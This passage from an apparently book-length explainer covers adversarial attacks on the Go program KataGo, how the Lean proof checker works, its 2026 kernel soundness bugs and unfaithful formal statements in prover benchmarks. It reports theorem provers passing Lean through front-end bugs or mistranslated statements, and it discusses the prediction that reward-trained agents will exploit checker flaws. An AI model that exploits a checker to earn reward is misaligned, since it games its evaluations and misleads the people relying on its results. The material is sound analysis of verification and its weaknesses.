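*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) later used the ownership predictions for another purpose, measuring the tension in a position by making small changes to the board and observing how the predicted ownership shifts.

### Two ways to beat KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) showed that a weak player can beat KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player. Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary learned in the same way as AlphaZero, except that it played every training game against a fixed copy of KataGo and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could not see the network's parameters, and in the games it could only place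 stones or pass, like any other player.

Wang and colleagues first trained the adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo so that it wouldn't lose every game at the start, and switched to stronger versions as it improved. The additional training targets also helped, because the adversary could learn from who owned each point at the end of a game, even one it lost.

The first successful attack depended on how computers score Go. When people finish a game, they agree on which stones are dead, meaning they could not be saved, and remove them. The rules in the experiment skip this step, so an empty area that borders stones of both colors counts for neither player. The adversary secured a small corner and scattered dead stones through KataGo's much larger territory. KataGo then passed, as a person might in a position that looks won. The adversary also passed, which ended the game, and won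 on points. It was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search.

KataGo made a real mistake under the criterion it was trained on, although most Go players would say it had won those games. It had trained with these scoring rules among others, and its network receives the rules in force as an input. Wang and colleagues had also switched off the options that make it pass in a more human way. The mistake matters only where the training criterion differs from human custom. Once the researchers barred KataGo from passing while the outcome could still change, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

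They then trained a new adversary against this protected version. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring, a weakness unrelated to scoring. KataGo typically rates its own chance of winning above 99% until just before the capture, often until the last move. The adversary won 97% of games against the unprotected KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% when KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

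The adversary loses to human amateurs, but people can copy its strategy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving it nine free stones, a head start with which a human professional would almost never lose.

KataGo differs from AlphaZero in several ways, but AlphaZero's design is vulnerable too. Wang and colleagues cite another team whose attack on an AlphaZero replica won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it used 800 simulations per move.

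### Attempts at a defense

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with the ring attack already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a network trained this way, even when KataGo used only 32 simulations per move. But after further training against the new networks, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations per move, using a slightly different form of the same attack.

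Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own, which by then included many more attack positions. The second alternated between attack and defense for nine rounds, so KataGo learned to resist each new adversary before the next one trained against it. The third was the vision transformer, which would have helped if convolution had caused the weakness. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

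| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defense | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in May 2023, trained on attack positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo in December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in May 2024, with positions from newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
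| Go program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these attacks use rings of stones, and they differ in details that matter little to a human defender, such as the size of the ring or the shape of the stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This attack beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 simulations per move, but was less effective when KataGo searched more.

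The defenses did make attacks take more computing. After the nine rounds, one newly trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096. KataGo also needed fairly little computing to learn to resist any particular attack, so Tseng and colleagues suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

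Their tests end with a network from May 2024, so they don't show how well later versions resist. In December 2025, Samvelyan still cited the original result of more than 97% as evidence that strong game-playing programs can be vulnerable. He also describes a faster method that searches directly for situations a program handles badly, without training an adversary.

### What winning against oneself measures

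AlphaZero and KataGo trained toward the right goal, because people want a Go program to win. But they practiced only against themselves, and a program can win those games without being able to beat every opponent.

Training reduces a program's average error over the positions that occur in its own games, and a type of position that almost never occurs contributes almost nothing to that average, however large the error. An opponent chooses half of the moves, so it can steer the game toward rare positions where the program's error is large. Giant rings of stones seem to be such positions. The effect of the first defense fits this explanation, since fewer than one training game in a thousand was enough to stop the original attack.

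It cannot be the whole explanation, because KataGo learned to handle the rings it had seen and still failed against similar ones. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, since a program that meets only opponents that match its strength and judge positions the same way is unlikely to explore further, but they do not rule out a more general weakness in deep learning. Training against a variety of opponents might help, though it would take more computing.

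Wang and colleagues note that idealized versions of self-play provably arrive at a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. This loop contradicts some researchers' expectation that strong players of games like Go would fall into a clear order of strength. Comparing a program with its own earlier versions cannot reveal such a loop, so steady progress in self-play doesn't rule one out.

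One condition for stating only the goal is that a system practices in the setting where it will be used, or in an exact copy of it. These results narrow that condition, because a Go program's setting includes its opponents. The simulated board was an exact copy, but the practice opponents differed from those the program faced in use.

The adversary is another example of what a learner can achieve from a stated goal. Its only instruction was to beat KataGo, and it discovered weaknesses that Wang and colleagues know of nobody exploiting before, although KataGo had been public since 2019 and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it. An amateur can beat the adversary because it learned little besides how to beat KataGo.

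## How a proof checker decides, and how far its verdict can be trusted

A program that has the rules of chess can replay a finished game and report who won. A proof checker similarly goes through a finished proof and reports whether the proof establishes the theorem. AlphaProof and many later AI systems rely on Lean, a proof checker that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), mathematicians have embraced Lean more widely than any other proof assistant.

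Mathematicians usually leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in, but Lean checks only formal proofs. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The check takes so many steps that a computer generally does it. His examples include the four-color theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem.

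### From two lines of text to a verdict

Here is a complete theorem in Lean. It says that if "p and q" is true, then so is "q and p".

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor; exact h.right; exact h.left
```

The first line is the statement. It introduces two arbitrary propositions, p and q, and a hypothesis h, which is a proof of p ∧ q ("p and q"). The claim, q ∧ p, comes after the last colon that stands alone. The second line contains three tactics, which are commands for building a proof. Lean processes the theorem in four steps:

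1. The elaborator, a kind of translator, turns the statement into the much plainer language of the kernel, Lean's small core program.
2. Lean runs the tactics. At first there is one goal, to prove q ∧ p. The tactic `constructor` splits it into two goals, q and p. Then `exact h.right` settles the first with the second half of h, and `exact h.left` settles the other with the first half.
3. The tactics leave behind a proof term, an expression that records the whole proof. Here it is essentially `And.intro h.right h.left`, where `And.intro` is the rule that combines proofs of two propositions into a proof of both.
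4. The kernel works out what the term proves. Since h proves p ∧ q, its right half proves q and its left half proves p, so the whole term proves q ∧ p. That matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the theorem, and later proofs can use it.

If a faulty tactic had put the two halves in the wrong order, the term would have proved p ∧ q. The kernel would have rejected the term because p ∧ q differs from the statement. The verdict depends only on the term, so it doesn't matter whether a person, a tactic or a language model produced it.

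People writing proofs see the current goals on screen and choose the next tactic. De Moura, in *Lean*, compares this display to a game board and the tactics to moves. Longer proofs also use earlier theorems, mostly from a shared library called Mathlib. It contains more than 250,000 theorems, according to *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a service for checking Lean proofs. These theorems ultimately rely on axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. Lean has three standard axioms, including the axiom of choice, which most mathematicians use freely.

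### Why checking is easier than finding

The proof term specifies which rule to use at each step, so the kernel only has to check that the rule applies there. Someone looking for a proof has to find such a term among unlimited possibilities, and a failed search doesn't show that no proof exists.

Checking a proof can be much easier than determining whether one exists. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes an online collaboration in which more than fifty people studied which of 4,694 simple algebraic laws, such as x ∘ y = y ∘ x, imply which others. One law implies another exactly when a finite chain of substitutions, each using the first law, turns one side of the second law into the other. Checking such a chain only requires comparing each line with the one before, but mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can determine whether a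 chain exists.

The group settled all 22,028,942 questions in about seven months, with Lean checking the proofs. Fast automated methods settled most of the questions. The hardest, a case where one law does not imply another, took several months, and its Lean proof is just over 4,000 lines long.

Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare a proof term to a certificate in cryptography. In both cases, a small trusted checker can verify the result of a search that nobody has to trust.

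### What has to be right

A checker is sound if it never accepts an invalid proof. Bolan and colleagues define a soundness bug in Lean as an error that lets someone get the kernel to approve a proof of the proposition False. Every statement follows from False, so one such proof can be used to prove anything, including the negation of a known theorem.

The trusted base is all the code that must be correct for a verdict to hold. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* identifies it as the source code of whichever checker someone uses. The elaborator and the tactics are not part of it, because the kernel checks their output. This leaves little code to scrutinize. *The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2026) puts the kernel at about 8,000 lines of C++.

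The trusted base grows when a proof relies on compiled code. Lean's kernel could carry out a calculation with millions of steps, but slowly. A tactic called `native_decide` instead compiles the calculation into an ordinary program, runs it and adds the answer as an axiom. The theorem then also depends on Lean's compiler, its runtime system and a large external code generator. Some library functions also have faster handwritten replacements, which must agree exactly with the originals. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that errors in this extra code have produced proofs of False.

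Extra axioms also add to what people have to trust. Lean lets an author declare any statement an axiom, even the theorem they are supposed to prove. It also has a placeholder for missing proofs, `sorry`, which counts as an axiom. Both are useful for work in progress. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through earlier theorems. The Equational Theories Project accepted only a small set of axioms and banned `native_decide`, partly to guard against AI-generated proofs that exploit loopholes.

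### Success messages without a proof

A bug outside the kernel can also mislead users. Lean has a tactic that searches the library for useful theorems. In versions before 4.20, an error in the front end, the part that processes what users write, meant the tactic could report success when no theorem had passed the ordinary kernel check. The usual warning about a missing proof didn't appear.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues found this fault behind at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a theorem-proving model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. One was for a problem in miniF2F, a collection of competition mathematics problems. The other two, from the model's 7-billion-parameter version, were for problems in PutnamBench, which draws on a university competition. The kernel had never approved these proofs, so the mistake wasn't in the kernel.

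Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that increases their reward. Three proofs are weak evidence for such a broad claim. They don't show whether the model had learned to use the bug or had found it by accident while trying a legitimate tactic. Either way, the proofs counted as successes, and a training program that relied on Lean's messages would have rewarded them.

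The security company Trail of Bits later found another fault outside the kernel while using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to review code. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean's editor displaying check marks next to a nonsensical proof of the theorem. An error in a function that cuts up strings of text caused the fault, which affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

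### The kernel bugs of 2026

Before 2026, few people worried about the kernel itself. In December 2025, Bolan and colleagues advised readers they could usually ignore the possibility of a kernel error because the kernel was so well tested. It did have a few known bugs. A project to prove a Lean checker correct, begun in Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024), had uncovered one soundness bug.

The first of the new bugs became known in July. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the notes for a release on July 22, credits Patrick Hulin, who found it with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug let a hostile program running in the same process as the kernel get a false theorem accepted. Such programs could already do this in cruder ways, so the bug added little danger.

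Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Kumar's disproof contained no placeholder, and the kernel accepted it, but it was false.

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) attributes the error to a missing check on nested inductive types, which are data types defined partly in terms of other types that contain them. Lean's front end performs this check, but programs written in Lean can send definitions straight to the kernel, bypassing it. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. The developers had a fix within an hour and released it the same day.

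More surprisingly, the disproof had also passed nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust. Nanoda's bug was a different one, which its maintainers had fixed a week earlier, and Kumar's disproof passed the older version by exploiting both bugs. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

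De Moura concludes that independent kernels still help, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs. Paulson, who has worked on other proof assistants, is less impressed. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported several errors that nanoda did catch. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had helped the developers find them with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity. These were deliberate tests, so they don't show how often a second kernel would catch a bad proof submitted in earnest.

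The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists twelve kernel changes from this period. Five fixed soundness bugs, one fixed a possible soundness bug, and the others were corrections or extra precautions. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), from August 21, adds several more faults:

- An incorrect test for whether an expression is a proposition. OpenAI's internal models generated an exploit, and nanoda also accepted the false proof.
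- An error in how the kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons. Selsam found it using OpenAI's models, and an OpenAI agent then wrote two exploits. Nanoda rejected both.
- A memory error in the software that runs the kernel, which could occur on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory.
- Errors in old versions of an external library for calculating with very large numbers.

The last two show that even 8,000 lines of correct kernel code would not have been enough, because the kernel runs on other software. Version 4.34.0, released on September 14, again focused on the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) reports three soundness issues found by adversarial testing with AI, though these may include bugs already patched in August.

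AI models therefore helped with most of these discoveries, but people had generally asked them to look for bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked. The LessWrong post *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug* predicts that this will change if agents have to get past a formal checker to earn reward. The bugs found in 2026 make that prediction more plausible, since they show that current models can find such exploits when asked.

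### Stricter checks

How much checking a proof needs depends on who wrote it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may exploit the checker. It puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the second group and describes four increasingly strict checks:

| Check | What it establishes | What it can still miss |
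|---|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | The kernel accepted a proof of this theorem | Gaps in earlier theorems that the proof uses |
| List of axioms | The proof contains no placeholder, unexpected axiom or compiled calculation, even indirectly | Theorems that a program added without a kernel check |
| Second check of the stored proofs | Every stored proof passes the kernel again | Corrupted files, or code that changes how Lean reads the statement |
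| Comparator | The proof establishes the statement in a separate, trusted file | Errors in the kernel, in comparator itself or in the sandbox |

Comparator is a program that checks proofs from untrusted sources. It builds the proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what hostile code can do, and then exports the proof term. It confirms that the theorem matches the trusted statement and uses only permitted axioms, and has the kernel check the term outside the sandbox.

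That procedure protects against the bug that Hulin found, but the export does not stop some other kernel bugs. Two of the five soundness bugs fixed in version 4.33.0 affected comparator, including the one behind the Collatz disproof. The developers have since made nanoda a default part of comparator's online version.

De Moura argues in *The State of Lean* that if several independent kernels accept a proof, a bug affecting all of them is very unlikely. This argument works well for accidental errors. If two kernels each accepted one in 100 bad proofs, and their faults were unrelated, both would accept only one in 10,000. But someone trying to get a bad proof accepted doesn't submit proofs at random, and can combine a weakness in one kernel with a weakness in the other, as the Collatz disproof did. Kernels may also share faults. Lean4lean, the checker from Carneiro's project, had the same bug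 as the official kernel because that part of the design was copied.

A stronger defense is to prove that a kernel is sound. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, October 2026) announced con-leche, a kernel that Anthropic's Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's supervision. The proof shows that con-leche's checking method cannot accept a proof of False, provided the set theory behind it is consistent. It rules out programming mistakes in the kernel, but not in the compiler and runtime that con-leche depends on. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same method. Lean now includes both versions, along with nanoda and lean4lean, and one command checks a project with all of them. Mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November.

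These tools only help if people run them. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI had released the month before, about 45% of them with Lean code. By mid-November, nobody had systematically run the recommended tests on that code. De Moura says that the current method of using external kernels doesn't scale to one Lean project with more than 50 million lines, twenty times as many as Mathlib. No kernel can detect a badly worded theorem. All six kernels in comparator's online version accepted a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture from Karazoupis's *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

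### Lean and the chess scorer

Stating only the goal requires, among other things, a checker that judges every attempt correctly and with little computation. Lean is almost always correct on proofs that weren't designed to deceive it. Xin and colleagues compared their own checker, which rejects placeholders, extra axioms and altered statements but doesn't recheck everything, with comparator on 1,000 real requests. Comparator reached a verdict on 938 of them, and their checker agreed with it on all 938. The requests came from users who weren't trying to cheat, and Xin and colleagues say that a proof crafted to deceive their checker could get past it.

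Lean can also reject a correct proof or fail to reach a verdict on it. The kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal sometimes misses a true equality, and since August the kernel has limited the size of the numbers it handles. In the same comparison, comparator ran out of time on 62 requests, each with a ten-minute limit. These failures matter less than false acceptances, because a prover can often write the proof another way, but they still leave some correct work unrewarded.

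The stricter check is slow. Comparator took a median of 95.7 seconds per proof, against 0.97 seconds for the faster checker. AlphaZero's chess training used the results of 44 million games. Checking that many proofs one after another at those speeds would take about 133 years with comparator and 16 months with the faster checker. Many machines can share the work, but determining the result of a chess game takes less computation, because a program only has to look at the final position and a few facts about the game's history.

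Chess scoring is also harder to attack. AlphaZero could only choose from a list of legal moves, so it could not interfere with the program keeping score. A Lean proof is a program and can run other code while Lean processes it, which is why comparator needs a sandbox. Requiring a prover to submit only a proof term would remove much of this risk, but the kernel bugs that survived export would remain.

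An error in a proof checker can also do more damage than an error in a game program. If a chess program misjudged a rare type of draw, a learner could exploit the mistake only in games that reached that type of position. A soundness bug in Lean's kernel would let a learner pass every task, however hard, with the same trick. The bug would at least be easy to detect, because the learner could also use it to prove statements that mathematicians know to be false.

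## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

The kernels that accepted Karazoupis's misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture worked correctly. The proof established the formal statement, but that statement did not express Goldbach's conjecture.

A formal statement is faithful if it expresses what people meant. Even a sound checker can approve a correct proof of the wrong theorem. The kernel cannot detect the mismatch, because it checks the proof against the formal statement alone. A Lean file may include the problem in English, but only in a comment, which Lean ignores.

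Chess leaves little room for a mismatch between the formal statement and what was meant, because its rules define what counts as winning. A mathematical problem usually exists in somebody's head or in a published paper before anyone writes it in Lean, and the Lean version can state a different problem by mistake.

### Subtraction that stops at zero

If you subtract 1 from a number and then add 1, you get the number back. Someone might write this in Lean as follows:

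```
theorem back_again (n : ℕ) : n - 1 + 1 = n
```

The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers, which in Lean are 0, 1, 2 and so on. They include no negative numbers, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. The theorem holds for n = 5, since 5 − 1 = 4 and 4 + 1 = 5. For n = 0, Lean calculates 0 − 1 = 0 and then 0 + 1 = 1, which is not 0. One exception makes the statement false, so no prover can prove it. The author could repair it by adding the hypothesis that n is positive, or by replacing ℕ with ℤ, the integers, which include negative numbers.

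Other operations have similar conventions. In Lean, 2/0 is 0, and so is the real square root of −1.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a less obvious case in FormalMath, a collection of 5,560 problems in Lean. The problem defines M as the set of numbers a² + 1 and N as the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. It asks for a proof that N contains all of M and something more. The Lean version uses natural numbers, so b² − 4b becomes 0 whenever it should be negative:

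| b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b² − 4b + 5 in ordinary arithmetic | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| b² − 4b + 5 in Lean's natural numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

M consists of 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on. In ordinary arithmetic, N contains all these numbers and also 1, so the problem's claim that M is contained in N is true. In the Lean version, N lacks 2, so the claim is false, and M contains all of N instead.

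### Hypotheses that nothing can satisfy

A bad translation can also make a hard problem trivial. If a theorem's hypotheses contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, and logicians call the theorem vacuous.

An early version of CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems, misstated a problem from the 2011 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The problem concerns an endless, repeating string of the letters a and b. A period is a distance by which you can shift the string without changing it, and the problem calls the smallest period N. To express "smallest", the Lean version required that no number below N be a period. But 0 is below N, and shifting a string by 0 never changes it, so 0 counts as a period and no string satisfies the hypothesis. A prover could therefore derive a contradiction in a few steps and complete the proof without solving the actual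 problem. Requiring only that no *positive* number below N be a period is enough to fix the error, and the collection's maintainers have since corrected the statement.

### What the audits found

Ammanamanchi and colleagues presented their audit at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. It covers 13 released variants of five collections that researchers use to test theorem provers, with 10,318 problems in total. The team wrote programs that look for risky patterns, such as division or the subtraction of natural numbers. When a program finds one, it tries to prove that the pattern is harmless, for example that the divisor cannot be zero, and reports the pattern if it cannot. Other programs look for values that disprove a theorem, hypotheses that nothing can satisfy, and unproved axioms.

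The programs reported 4,833 findings, and a computer could certify 398 of them as real defects. The total is not an error rate, because most findings are only warnings and seven variants of one collection, miniF2F, are counted separately. The number of certified defects is not an error rate either, since half of them are uses of axioms in a single collection, ProverBench. But the programs also miss defects, because they cannot detect when a translator has left out part of a problem. For example, a 1983 Olympiad problem requires a proof of an inequality and the cases in which the two sides are equal, but some Lean versions include only the inequality.

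Defects in formal statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two provers 20 problems with certified defects that made them unprovable, and neither prover solved any. After the team corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other two. Unprovable problems therefore lower a score for reasons unrelated to skill. Incomplete problems raise it because they are easier than the originals. When the team tested provers on a corrected version of ProofNet, a collection of university-level problems, success rates fell.

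*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) reports differences between the English and Lean statements for more than half of miniF2F's 488 problems, and 16 problems that nobody could prove as written. The paper also tests systems that translate the English problem into Lean and then prove it. With one combination of translator and prover, Lean accepted proofs for 77.5% of the test problems, but the figure fell to 49.2% after excluding proofs of heavily simplified problems. On a repaired version of the collection, the two figures were 74.2% and 69.7%.

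In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu examined published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and another prover, Kimina-Prover-72B. The kernel accepted all 635, although 11 relied on compiled calculations. (Ammanamanchi and colleagues traced one of DeepSeek's claimed miniF2F proofs to a front-end bug, so the two teams may have examined different files.) But 15.2% of DeepSeek's items from the miniF2F test set failed when Yang and colleagues scored how well the statements matched the original problems. This rate is an estimate, because the scores came from a program that compares the meaning of texts, but it is within 1.2 percentage points of a rate that human experts found in other work. Yang and colleagues had no miniF2F proofs to check for a third system, Goedel-Prover-V2, because its "released proofs" were the problem statements with placeholders where the proofs should be.

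### Erdős Problem 124

All these collections consist mainly of problems with known answers, so people can usually tell what a statement should say. This is harder with open problems. The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left many of them scattered across his papers. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Thomas Bloom began collecting them in 2023 for his own use and put the list on a website.

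Problem 124 is about numbers that have only the digits 0 and 1 in some base. For example, 10 is 101 in base 3, and 5 is 11 in base 4, so 15 is the sum of one such number from each base. The problem is to determine whether, for suitable sets of bases, every sufficiently large whole number is the sum of such numbers, at most one from each base.

Erdős asked this in two forms. The harder form, from a 1996 paper with three colleagues, also requires each number to end in a certain number of zeros in its base. This rules out both 10 and 5, and with bases 3, 4 and 7 no other choice adds up to 15. It also requires the bases to have no common factor, since multiples of 3, for example, can only add up to multiples of 3. The easier form, without the zeros, appears in two 1997 problem collections.

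In November 2025, Boris Alexeev gave a Lean statement of the easier form to Aristotle, a theorem prover from the company Harmonic, and Aristotle proved it. Lean users soon discussed the result in a forum thread, *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, Buzzard and Xue, 2025), where Kevin Buzzard wanted someone who knew Erdős's problems to confirm the statement before everyone got excited. Bloom replied that the proof was correct and solved a problem Erdős had asked, but that the problem was about as hard as a competition problem and the 1996 question apparently remained open. Google DeepMind, which maintains the collection of Lean statements that Alexeev used, lists the two forms separately and credits him and Aristotle with the easier one.

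Erdős probably intended something harder. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who says that Erdős left out a key hypothesis, so the problem follows from a known result. Bloom also thinks Erdős may have miswritten the question, but calls this pure speculation. He finds it odd that the 1996 paper does not mention the easy argument, which suggests its four authors overlooked it.

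The easier wording came from Erdős, so Ammanamanchi and colleagues are wrong to describe this case as an error in the formal statement that Aristotle exploited. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper about Google DeepMind's collection, reports that the Lean statement did contain an unintended extra hypothesis at first, but Aristotle's proof did not use it. Problem 480 is a better example of a translation error. Its Lean statement had "m ≠ 0" where the problem needed "n ≠ 0", and the mathematician John Baez notes that Aristotle found a trivial proof by exploiting the mistake.

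### Erdős Problem 728

People also had to settle what Problem 728 meant. It asks how large a + b − n can be if a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. Without restrictions, the answer is trivial, because if a = n, then a + b − n = b, the two products are equal, and b can be as large as you like. An interesting version has to exclude such cases, for example by keeping both a and b below a fixed fraction of n.

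According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026), Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof on January 4, 2026, which Aristotle had produced from an argument by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. The problem's wording on Bloom's website was vague, and the proof settled only one reading. People on the website's forum discussed what Erdős had meant, agreed on an interpretation and judged the proof a partial result. Barreto then asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend its argument to the agreed version, and Aristotle produced a formal proof by January 6.

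Sothanaphan calls this the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully solved by AI on its own. That seems fair for the mathematics, since Barreto says nobody supplied a mathematical idea. But people chose the success criterion, and only after a proof had shown that the existing one was ambiguous.

### Correct proofs about the wrong game

The same gap appears when a formal statement describes something outside mathematics. In *Algebraic World Model* (2026), Pan, Yuan and colleagues built an AI system that plays unfamiliar puzzle games, works out their rules, writes the rules in Lean and proves facts about the games. To test it, they changed two levels so that the player's budget was one unit too small to win. In all six runs, the system produced a proof that no sequence of moves could win within the budget, and Lean's kernel accepted it.

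The conclusion was right each time, but two runs were wrong about the minimum number of units needed to win. One proved that a level took at least 20 units when the true minimum was 19. The system had not discovered that the block in that game can collect fuel by growing onto it, so it had proved a true theorem about a slightly different game. The other run proved a minimum of 47 instead of 36. Pan and colleagues then told the system only that a win with fewer units existed. It played more, corrected its rules and proved new bounds, which they count as correct. A third run had reached the right minimum of 19 even though its rules were wrong about where the block could collect fuel.

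Pan and colleagues also planted errors to see which ones their checks would catch. A certificate here is the data Lean uses to verify a bound.

| Planted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| Invalid certificate | 12 of 12 |
| Mismatch between the Python and Lean versions of the rules | 3 of 3 |
| Reversed bound | 3 of 3 |
| Vacuous theorem | 6 of 6 |
| Wrong rule of the game | 0 of 18 |
| Wrong goal or wrong version of the rules | 0 of 6 |

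A separate audit of the theorem statements found the vacuous theorems, which the kernel would have accepted. Neither the audit nor the kernel could detect a wrong rule, because the evidence against it was in the game rather than in the Lean file.

A formal proof can still help someone find a wrong rule by showing which rules the conclusion depends on. In another experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 received a set of rules with one planted error and had to find a move that contradicted them. On one level it succeeded in 16 of 42 runs. When it also received a list of the rules the proof used, it succeeded in 29, though it still had to play the game to find the contradiction.

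### Can provers find the bad statements?

Provers may be able to solve much of this problem. They may easily refute a false statement or prove a vacuous one, so a suspiciously quick result is a reason to reread the statement. Google DeepMind relies on this check, regularly running AlphaProof and other provers on its collection to try to prove and disprove each statement. *Formal Conjectures* reports that the results mainly reveal bad statements, and that the project has fixed 291 of these by this and other means.

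But many errors make a problem neither trivial nor false. The project's maintainers audited a fixed set of 100 statements after releasing it and found at least 14 that were unfaithful:

- Seven had slightly changed meanings but were still valid problems, at least as hard as the originals.
- Four were unprovable as written.
- Three were weaker than intended, and at most two of these had a trivial shortcut.

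A suspiciously easy proof would therefore reveal at most two or three of the 14. Disproofs could in principle reveal the four unprovable statements, but AlphaProof disproved nothing in ten runs on the same set. These were single attempts, and a longer search might have done better.

An easy proof also doesn't show that the formal statement is wrong. Problem 124 had an easy proof, and its Lean statement matched what Erdős had published closely enough for the proof to count. Bloom notes that many problems on his website may have stayed open only because nobody had looked at them in decades. As provers improve, they will prove more of the faithful statements quickly, so a quick proof will be weaker evidence that the statement is wrong.

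### Who decides

For now, people settle the remaining cases. Every statement in Google DeepMind's collection needs approval from reviewers who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics, and any claimed solution to an open problem prompts another manual inspection. Contributors also check that new definitions behave as expected by proving simple facts about them. More than 2,100 of the collection's 7,559 statements are such tests.

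Sometimes the reviewers have to change the original problem. Problem 978 on Bloom's website was to determine whether the values of certain polynomials avoid high powers infinitely often. Several attempts to write it in Lean showed that it needed extra conditions, which the English version now includes.

It also helps to settle the formal statement before anyone has a proof. When OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations with an external force can blow up in finite time, its Lean proof used a statement already in Google DeepMind's collection, with only technical changes. OpenAI therefore could not have made the problem easier by rewording it.

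Automated judges cannot yet reliably replace people in checking whether a formal statement matches the original. Ospanov and colleagues tested a judge that translates a Lean statement back into English and asks a language model whether it matches the original. It approved 97.5% of one translator's output on the miniF2F test set, but people approved only 62.7%. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for specific kinds of error. It caught 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. A model like this can narrow down what people need to read, but people still have to make the final decision.

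Reading a statement usually takes far less work than reading its proof, so human review is practical for a famous conjecture. Reviewers can still miss errors, as they did with the 14 unfaithful statements in Google DeepMind's set. Human review is also too slow for training, because provers such as AlphaProof are trained on millions of statements that a model has translated into Lean.

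## How AlphaProof and later provers learn from the checker's verdict

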